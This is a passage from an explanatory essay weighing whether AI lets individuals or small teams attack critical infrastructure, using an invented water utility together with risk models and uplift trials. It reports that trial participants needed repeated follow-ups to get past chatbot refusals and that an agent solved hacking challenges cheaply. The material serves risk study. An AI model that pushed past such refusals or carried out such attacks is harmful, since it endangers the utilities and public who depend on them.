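# Could AI let individuals and small teams disable banks, power grids and national security? The argument and the evidence

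## What is meant by safeguards, leverage and evidence

Critical infrastructure means the organisations, facilities and systems that a society cannot easily do without, among them the suppliers of food, energy and transport and the offices of government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on AI risks, uses the term in roughly that sense. Water works, payment networks and national defence are all safeguards: the failure of any of them would expose many people to harm. (AI developers use the same word for the filters and refusals inside a model, which are a separate matter.)

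These systems have been safe partly because they are hard to attack. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, points out in an essay on infrastructure that an attacker has to get in, develop an attack, plant it, avoid detection and then carry it out, and that even states with large resources take years over this and often fail. Defenders could therefore assume that anyone able to do serious damage belonged to a large organisation. The question is whether AI that anyone can obtain now gives a small team enough capability to defeat protections that rest on this assumption. A small team here means one person or a handful of people, without the resources of a state or a large criminal group. Such a team would gain leverage, which is the harm an attacker can cause relative to the people, skill, time and money it takes.

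Another worry about AI is that a government or company will use it to gather power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses this and destruction by individuals in separate chapters of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks the seizure of power probably deserves more concern. The remedies can conflict, because tightly restricting access to the strongest models denies them to a lone attacker but leaves more power with whoever controls them.

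### A water utility and its computers

Ostley Water is an invented utility that supplies 60,000 people from one treatment works. Real water systems in the US came under attack in 2026. Ostley's office computers, which handle email, bills and staff records, are information technology, or IT. The computers that run its treatment works and pumping stations are operational technology, or OT. The US standards agency NIST defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Lifts, railway signals and door locks can also run on OT, and NIST notes that all critical infrastructures contain it. At the lowest level, Ostley's OT has programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, which are small industrial computers that each operate a few pieces of equipment. One PLC reads the level in a storage tank and starts a pump when the level drops too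 low.

The same kind of interference does different damage on each side. Making Ostley's billing system unavailable would disrupt the company's business for about a month, but changing the sensor readings at the treatment works could cause the systems that keep the water safe to fail.

Software on both sides contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to do harm. An exploit is a working method of using one. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability, and it protects Ostley only once Ostley has installed it. An intruder doesn't always need a vulnerability, since a stolen password is often enough.

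An agent is an AI model that uses tools and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A user's lack of skill matters less with an agent than with a chatbot, because a chatbot gives advice that the user needs skill to follow, while an agent does the work itself, detects what failed and tries again.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither and cannot take the model back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually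 large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Still, "AI that anyone can obtain" has to include models roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling, with safeguards, some months earlier.

### From intent to social harm

Between a person who wishes Ostley ill and a town in real trouble lie six steps.

1. Choose a target. The attacker settles on Ostley and learns what it runs and who works there.
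2. Break in. The attacker gets onto the office network, or into a supplier that has access to it.
3. Reach the part that matters. From email and billing, the attacker gets to the machines that control treatment and pumping.
4. Cause an effect. Pumps stop, or the operators can no longer see what the plant is doing.
5. Have it spread. The trouble passes beyond the utility, to a hospital or to other towns.
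6. Outlast the repair. The harm continues after Ostley's staff have started running the plant by hand and restoring their systems.

Large-scale harm requires all six steps, so its chance is the product of the chances of each step. But some attackers can combine steps. If Ostley has connected a controller directly to the internet, for example, breaking in and reaching the part that matters become one step.

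Security specialists have long described attacks as chains of this kind. In 2011 three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain, which runs from reconnaissance to the intruder's final actions inside an office network. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that an attack on a plant needs a second stage. Engineers design each plant's controls around its particular process, so an attacker who wants a specific physical result must learn that process, develop an attack that fits it, and test the attack on similar or identical equipment. This can take a long time, and buying the equipment may attract a government's attention.

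How much of the second stage an attacker needs depends on their aim. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, which is in turn easier than doing so while keeping the option to attack again. Disruption can even happen by accident, because scanning an industrial network sometimes knocks equipment offline. A clumsy intruder might well stop Ostley's pumps for an afternoon, but making the water unsafe while every screen looks normal would be much harder.

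Neither chain covers the last two steps, which depend less on the attacker than on everyone else. Harm can spread by a cascade, in which the loss of one part overloads or disables others in turn. It can also spread through a shared dependency, a product or supplier on which many institutions rely. If two hundred utilities use the same remote-access software as Ostley, one flaw reaches them all. Whether the harm outlasts the repair depends on resilience, the ability to resist, absorb and recover from a shock. A hospital gains some resilience from having its own water tank, and Ostley would lose some if its engineers forgot how to run the pumps by hand.

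AI helps with these steps unevenly. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or knowledge. The Google DeepMind team argued that the main danger is AI making these stages drastically easier, rather than speeding up stages that are already easy, because the difficulty of the bottlenecks has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups.

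AI could collect public information about Ostley's staff, draft a convincing email and search software for flaws. It could probably also make sense of stolen engineering documents, which would help an attacker gain the process knowledge that Assante and Lee thought so important. It would not by itself provide a duplicate of Ostley's pumps to test on, and it would not affect whether the hospital has a tank.

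### Why AI use is not the same as AI uplift

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's success or speed, compared with the same attacker without it. Suppose someone breaks into Ostley's office network, and investigators find that a chatbot wrote the intruder's code. This shows that the intruder used AI, but not that AI made the difference, because the same person might have got in with tools copied from a website. Uplift is hard to observe because only one of the two cases, with AI or without it, actually happens.

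Suppose a hundred equally skilled people each try to break into a utility like Ostley. Thirty succeed with AI, and 25 would have succeeded without it. Investigators would find that AI was used in all 30 break-ins, even though it added only five. If AI also lets each person try four utilities in the time one used to take, at the same 30% success rate, the number of break-ins rises from 25 without AI to 120 with it. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first effect capability uplift, where people manage attacks that were beyond them, and the second throughput uplift, where they carry out the same kinds of attacks faster and in greater numbers. A small team could gain leverage from either.

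Public arguments often don't compare what attackers did with AI to what they could have done without it. BlueDot, for example, writes that AI shortens full operations "from years to months", and cites a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure in which Chinese attackers used Anthropic's model Claude. The case shows rather serious use of AI, but it can't show a saving of years without an estimate of how long the same group would have needed had it not used AI.

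Rising attack counts have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a one-year rise of 87% in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). It rates AI's contribution to the broader growth in ransomware attacks and data theft as limited and probably secondary to other causes, though it says some of the attackers would be unlikely to act at all without AI. Better detection can also raise the count. A lack of evidence of AI use also proves little, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any AI company.

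Researchers use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a research institute, has counted any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK institute has focused on harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model over an earlier one. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. If the comparison is always with last year's model, each new release may add only a little risk, but these small additions can add up to a large one. For the question of small teams, the relevant baseline is an attacker without AI, though such attackers are getting harder to find.

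### Grades of evidence

Evidence about AI and infrastructure comes in six grades, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | An example at Ostley | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | Taps run dry after an intrusion | Someone completed the steps against a real system | Whether AI made the difference, or how often this will happen |
| Attempts that failed | An operator spots the intruder and cuts the connection | Someone wanted to do it, and a particular defence held | How many attempts nobody noticed |
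| Controlled trials | Volunteers attack a copy of the network, half of them with AI | How much AI changed these people's results on these tasks | What newer AI, other people or a live utility would produce |
| Tests on simulated systems | An agent attacks the copy alone | What the agent can do under known conditions | Whether it would get past defenders who fight back |
| Models, in the sense of calculations | An economist estimates the cost of a week without water | What follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
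| Expert opinion | Engineers judge how long repairs would take | What informed people expect where data are missing | Whether they are right |

The best grade of evidence depends on the question. A real disaster shows that an attack is possible, but it is poor evidence of how much AI contributed, and even a modest trial is better for that purpose. Waiting for disasters also means accepting the harm they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting on weak evidence, which risks pointless rules, and waiting, which risks serious harm.

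Randomized trials are useful because chance decides who gets the AI. Outside a trial, the people who take up a new tool may already be keener or more skilled than those who don't, and random assignment evens out those differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists typical ways that trials still go wrong, such as volunteers in the no-AI group secretly using AI, developers updating the model halfway through, and tasks being short, artificial and unlike any real job. It advises treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and AI system.

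Such results also go out of date quickly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial that AISI commissioned, had 157 participants attempt cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The uplift from AI was statistically insignificant, so chance could explain the difference between the groups, though AI may still have had an effect. By June 2026, a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), had found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. But the follow-up compared agents with humans, whereas the trial compared humans who had AI with humans who did not. Newer models explain some of the change in findings, and the different comparison may also explain some.

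Tests on simulated systems usually take place on a cyber range, a mock network for testing attackers or defenders. One of AISI's ranges imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exercise begins with the attacker already at the point of entry. When AISI described its ranges in mid-2026, they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Finishing this range would therefore show that an agent can plan and persist through a long attack on office computers, but not that it could get through Ostley's office network unnoticed, let alone work the pumps. Test results can also understate a model's abilities, since testers may fail to draw out everything it can do.

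Calculations and expert opinion are harder to separate than the table suggests. To estimate which stages of an attack cost the most, Rodriguez and colleagues used records of past intrusions and also asked specialists for relative estimates, which they acknowledge are subjective and depend on context. Similarly, a precise-looking estimate of what an attack on Ostley would cost the town could depend mainly on someone's guess about how long the pumps would be off.

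## The argument that AI lets small teams do great damage, and the models that estimate it

The worry about small teams rests on four premises, from which a conclusion follows.

1. A few people want to cause harm on a large scale.
2. Most of them lack the skill to do it.
3. AI supplies the skill.
4. The systems that society depends on have weak points that a skilled attacker could use.
5. So the harm to expect from such people rises as AI spreads.

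### Who made the argument

The first premise is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that at some level of technological development, civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default. He calls this default the "semi-anarchic" condition. It is roughly the present world, where states have limited power to stop people before they act and limited ability to cooperate, and people have every sort of motive. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

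Such people can do little while destructive technology is hard to get or use. Bostrom fears a technology so destructive and easy to use that they alone would make devastation extremely likely. He calls this case "easy nukes". One possible example is home biology equipment that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. Both conditions matter, since a tool that lets many more people commit card fraud is easy to use but wouldn't cause devastation.

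Amodei gives the fullest defence of the second and third premises. He argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Rare exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber. AI would give a "disturbed loner" the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

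As an invented example, suppose that in a country of ten million adults, one in 10,000 wants to cause mass harm and one in 1,000 has the skill to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, about one person has both. If AI gave everyone the skill, 1,000 people would have both. If skilled people are less likely than others to want mass harm, as Amodei thinks, the starting number is lower and AI makes a bigger difference.

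BlueDot applies the argument to infrastructure. It writes that most infrastructure runs on flawed software, and that the difficulty of turning a flaw into a working attack has protected it. If that is right, the fourth premise was true long before AI, but it becomes dangerous only when the third is also true.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, named the power grid and the financial system as possible targets when he spoke at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. But he described an attack by a US adversary that gets superintelligence before others have AI good enough to defend themselves. That sounds more like a hostile state than a small team.

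Amodei doesn't put cyberattacks first either. He worries most about biology, and ranks cyberattacks below it because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. So the claim that a lone person with a chatbot will soon black out a country isn't quite part of the best-known versions of the argument, and it needs separate support.

### Multiplying it out

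The simplest way to put numbers on the argument is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 people each attack two small organisations a year. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5 million. Then suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the attempts each makes and doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds.

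| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts by each, per year | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 24 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $120 million |

The expected harm grows twelvefold, although no single factor more than triples. The argument's greatest strength is that AI can raise the total a lot without having a dramatic effect on any one factor.

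But the $120 million consists of 24 separate losses of $5 million. These are bad for the 24 victims, and insurers would notice, but no safeguard has failed in a way that affects the whole country. A catastrophe also requires more damage per successful attack, which the first three factors do not increase. In an attack on Ostley Water, the first four of the six steps determine the chance of success, while the damage depends heavily on the last two: whether the trouble spreads and whether it outlasts the repair.

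The product also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare huge ones. A single attempt each year with a 1.2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage also has an expected harm of $120 million, but in most years it would cause no damage. A government might reasonably care far more about the rare huge loss than the frequent small ones, so it needs to know the chance of a very large loss as well as the average.

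Multiplying the changes together also assumes that they don't affect each other. The extra 100 attackers may be less skilled than the first 100, and targets that face six times as many attempts may buy better protection. If the chance of success stayed at 1% for these reasons, the total would be $60 million. Easy profits could also draw in more attackers, which would raise the total.

### How one model gets from test scores to dollars

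*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate these quantities. Nine of its 20 authors did the work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, and the others came from companies, universities and research institutes, including Cisco, Harvard and RAND. The paper's approach was inspired by nuclear safety, where engineers moved from general assurances to explicit probabilities in the 1970s.

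They first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. They sorted attackers on a five-level scale from RAND. The bottom level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the top level is a leading state's highest-priority operation. They kept nine of the many possible combinations, favouring attacks that have often happened and that AI seemed likely to help with. They dropped combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure.

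For each scenario they then estimated the four quantities as they would be without useful AI. The fullest example is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attacker is a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million, which is at or beyond the upper end of what "small team" means here. Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success by splitting the attack into stages that must all succeed, each with a probability that depends on having completed the stage before. Each of the nine uncertain stages has at least a 50% chance of success, including 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code there and 70% for gaining an administrator's powers. The chance of completing all nine is 6.4%.

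Ten gangs making 200 attempts each therefore carry out 128 successful attacks a year. Each attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom, because only about 30% of victims pay. Losses total $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues then added the effect of AI. Trials measuring how much a given AI system helps with each stage would be ideal, but few exist, and nobody can run one with a real ransomware gang, so they used scores on two sets of test problems instead. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws whose discoverers earned rewards. The researchers asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular problem and all the easier ones, and to estimate how likely a gang with that AI would be to get through a particular stage.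 They also asked how many gangs there would be, how many attempts each would make and how much damage would result. Repeating these questions for progressively harder problems produces a curve relating test scores to each estimate.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached did this for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This scenario alone required 50 such answers from each person. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five security experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

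To carry the uncertainty through to the total, they turned each expert's guesses into probability curves. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. It did this 100,000 times for the figures below, producing a spread of possible totals instead of a single number. Using one expert per draw keeps each expert's views together, so a pessimist's number of gangs isn't multiplied by an optimist's chance of success.

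### Results for small and large targets

Murray and colleagues compared a world without useful AI to two scenarios. In the first, attackers have full use of the best AI of late 2025, which solved about half of the tasks in Cybench and an eighth of those in BountyBench. In the second, they have an AI that can solve essentially all of the tasks in both. The table shows the figures for ransomware against small firms, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges in brackets. The figures in the AI columns come from the simulated experts.

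| | Without useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts by each, per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total harm per year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

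The first two totals are almost identical, but they were calculated differently, so they don't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the other totals are the most likely values from the sampling. Because the spreads are so lopsided, the averages are well above those values. The spreads are probably more useful than the totals. With the AI of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

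The human experts, who answered for this scenario only, expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did. Their estimates of the increase could be more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

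Murray and colleagues distinguish several kinds of uplift to describe where the increases come from. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts (attackers times attempts per attacker) with AI, divided by the total without it. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. In the invented case above, volume uplift is six and efficacy uplift is two. Target uplift is how far AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger, richer and better-defended ones. It has no formula, so they looked for it by comparing pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in target size.

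The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of it. AI increased the estimated number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, which have revenues of $250 million to $1 billion. Successful attacks rose a lot on small firms but only modestly on large ones.

In the smaller of the two infrastructure scenarios, attackers cut off electricity to tens of thousands of customers of a regional distributor for hours or days. In the larger, about a million customers of a utility spanning several states lose power. Here the estimated number of groups attacking the large utility did rise relative to the number attacking the small one, mainly once AI could solve both test sets. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with the sophisticated exploits needed to attack the large utility, but that the stronger AI probably could.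 Even then, the estimated number of successful attacks rose less for the large utility than for the small one.

That is some evidence of target uplift, but not for small teams. The attackers in both electricity scenarios are among the world's most capable cyber organisations, on the level of Russian and Chinese state hacking groups. The scenarios with small teams involve invoice fraud, data theft using bought passwords, and the sale of stolen logins. AI did have large effects in these scenarios. The amateur fraudster got the biggest overall boost from the AI of late 2025, and the largest volume uplifts were for fraud and data theft. For small teams, then, the model mostly predicts more of the familiar kinds of crime.

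Murray and colleagues point out that if unskilled hackers never attack, say, a uranium-processing plant today, the starting number of attackers and attempts is zero. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so someone has to guess directly how many would try once AI made such an attack possible. The whole result then depends on that guess. The argument about small teams and critical infrastructure is largely about attacks of this type.

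### What the model leaves out

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they list many limitations. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so their estimates leave out the effect of the filters and refusals that AI companies build in. They didn't model how defenders would respond or use AI themselves. They also asked experts about average damage, and they think people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating an average. This last limitation is serious for anyone interested in catastrophe, who most wants to know how large the biggest losses could be.

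Some of the results also depend on details that have little to do with AI. Estimated harm from espionage and from ransomware against large firms fell when attackers had the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time could hinder attackers, but part of the fall came from their giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

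*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers' shorter account on the forum LessWrong, drew a more basic objection from a commenter, who doubted that splitting up the question helps at all. The commenter suggested showing experts the AI system and asking how much annual damage they expect. The experts would then, in the commenter's view, allow for things that the multiplication leaves out, such as criminals rushing towards a profitable attack, victims improving their defences, or governments stepping in when losses get very high.

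The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that with a broad question each expert may be imagining a different scenario. Splitting the question up also shows where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what to fix. The commenter answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but still disagree about the total, the modellers' choice of structure is hiding the real disagreement. That objection is hard to answer. The modellers said the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static, and agreed that treating the quantities as independent is a limitation. They would like to use both methods and check one against the other.

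The inputs are also out of date. AI models have become much better at developing exploits since late 2025, so the column for an AI that solves both test sets is probably the better guide to the end of 2026, though its figures were the experts' guesses about a system none of them had seen.

### When one success is enormous

Another model starts from attacks that already do very large damage when they succeed. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, focusing on those that destroy or lock data. It estimates that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. It would take 12,500 of Murray and colleagues' small-firm ransomware attacks to match NotPetya. The difference arises because many victims depend on the same widely used software.

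Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

They argue that one task, developing what they call elite exploits, holds back would-be attackers. These exploits spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker a high level of control and work against widely used software. Much of the evidence comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. With the hardest part already done, attackers used these exploits in both worms within two months.

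Halstead and Righetti then asked security experts and successful forecasters to suppose that an open-weight AI with no protections against misuse let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate calculation, which multiplied estimates of capability, willingness and damage, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major worm alone. Here the direct estimates and the calculation both showed a large increase, though only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey.

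This is the better case for the argument about small teams, because the attacker is one person and the damage is large. It still depends on AI reaching that level. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but they answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without protections would meet their condition.

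### Whether enough people want to do it

All of these estimates depend on how many people would attempt an attack, and perhaps hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm, even if they could. Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his own argument. Many violent people are disturbed and impulsive, and may not have the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them, or may not find the method appealing. He notes that killers tend to copy one another. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change.

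There is also evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. If people who want to cause mass harm already tend to be skilled, AI adds less than Amodei's argument implies. He replies that we would see this pattern anyway when attacks are hard, because only capable people succeed at them. Less capable people do act when little ability is needed, as in school shootings.

His main answer to the objection is that it is "very flimsy protection" to rely on few people wanting to do such harm. He argues that motives change, that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that a single attack could kill millions. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious across millions of people over a few years.

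This argument carries over only partly from biology to computers. Patience matters less if an agent does the work, and a hacker doesn't risk infection. But the claim that "it only has to happen once" is much weaker when a typical successful attack causes $0.8 million in damage. The claim holds for worms, but it holds for attacks on infrastructure only if the damage spreads or lasts.

The history of worms gives some direct evidence about intent. Halstead and Righetti report that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. They attribute the later decline to better security, and expect many people to try again if AI makes it easy. But the 2017 leak supports a less worrying explanation, that individuals may also have lost interest. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, yet states made the two worms that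 did great damage. One possible reason is that ransomware makes money and a destructive worm usually doesn't.

People can also cause wide harm without intending to, so the first premise is stronger than the argument needs. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, wanted money. The company shut down its fuel lines and, according to BlueDot, paid a $4.4 million ransom. Far more people want money than want destruction, and someone who carelessly used a powerful AI agent to get money could do damage that nobody planned.

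Yet lack of skill may not be these criminals' main obstacle. Some of the specialists who advised Murray and colleagues thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is being accepted by the groups that run it, one of which demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without joining a group, using old ransomware code that is freely available. Reputation also matters, because victims have to believe that a gang will keep its word. More attempts bring more risk of arrest, and what a small firm can pay limits the ransom however good the attacker's AI is.

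Counts of people who misuse AI help a little here. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that had used AI for cyber operations. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which it takes as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. The figures are fairly good evidence that attackers want AI's help. But they cover only people the company identified, and the risk rating measures how much the AI helped with an attack, so it is weak evidence of how many of the 832 would have shut down a water supply if they could.

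## Trials of people attacking test systems with and without AI

Few trials have measured how much AI helps an attacker, so Murray and colleagues had to ask experts. RAND ran one of these trials for AISI, with attackers below expert level, and published it in May 2026.

### The RAND trial

RAND's 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI chatbots, and the other half were a control group without them. The chatbots ran on leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

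The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker breaks into a practice system and proves it by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave participants eight hours and arranged the tasks into three attack chains, each a series of questions that led from the first steps to a complete attack.

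On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if luck in dividing up the participants would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A real effect can fail this test, especially when few people take part, so a result that is "not significant" does not show that there was no effect.

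Suppose that half of the people without AI succeed. The smallest true difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is then roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% rule, and 0.84, which comes from wanting an 80% chance of detection.

| People in each group | Smallest difference the trial would reliably detect |
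|---|---|
| 39 (half of each RAND group) | 32 points |
| 78 (about the size of each RAND group) | 22 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 1,568 | 5 points |

If half of RAND's participants were novices, the 18-point gain would have a margin of error of about 22 points. AI could have made novices slightly less successful or raised their success rate from 50% to 90%. Luck alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more about one time in nine. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helped novices on the easiest chain, but it doesn't show that AI failed to help them. A trial of RAND's size would probably also be too small to detect the five-point gain from AI in the earlier example of a hundred people attacking utilities like Ostley Water.

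RAND suggests that the larger estimate for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most. But the difference between novices and technical participants is less certain than either estimate, because it combines the uncertainty in both.

The harder chains are more informative. If the chatbots of 2025 had let a large share of people complete them, even a trial this small would have shown it, but it could have missed a low success rate. If none of 78 people succeed, the true rate could still be almost 4%, or nearly 400 successes if 10,000 similar people tried.

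### Getting started and getting refused

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If that's right, chatbots may increase the number of people who seriously attempt an attack more than they increase each person's chance of finishing one. It would also weaken the objection that many would-be attackers lack patience, because people who get an early result are less likely to give up.

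Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The speed figures also include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

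The chatbots' safety filters also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help from commercial models with their protections on. In 2025, an open-weight model without such protections would have refused less often but would also have been weaker.

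### Handing the attack to an agent

By the time RAND published these results, the AI in the trial was out of date. In a June 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write commands, run them and respond to the results. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers did little except deal with stuck processes.

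This makes the first result weaker evidence about what small teams can do with AI. In the trial, a person had to describe the problem to a chatbot, judge its answer, carry out the advice and work out what had gone wrong. A participant who couldn't do any one of these steps might fail even if the chatbot could provide the solution. With an agent, the person can delegate nearly all of this, so their skill matters much less. The trial is still some evidence about people who use a 2025 chatbot as an adviser, but an attacker in 2026 didn't need to work that way.

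The gap between the two sets of results is also far too large to be due to chance. People with chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges in eight hours, while the agent completed all of them in far less time.

Newer models may also give better advice. Similarly, in biology, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the AI in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices wrong answers, and that 2026 models did better. To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of delegation, a trial would need to randomly give some novices an agent, some a chatbot running on the same model, and some no AI.

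The follow-up had no novices in it, so it was not a trial of that kind. Researchers who had designed or studied the challenges wrote the prompts, and they knew that each challenge had a solution. A beginner would have to install the agent, phrase the request and notice when the agent had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation may put off some people, but point out that a chatbot can help with it. I suspect installation would stop few determined attackers.

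One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could quickly exploit real systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The leftover progress also makes that run a weaker test, because the agent didn't start from nothing.

### How well beginners delegate

Some evidence from hacking contests suggests that people can hinder an AI agent. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 contestants in a 24-hour event on a university campus. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't show what they would have done without one. The researchers analysed 2,299 of the contestants' chat messages to see how they used it.

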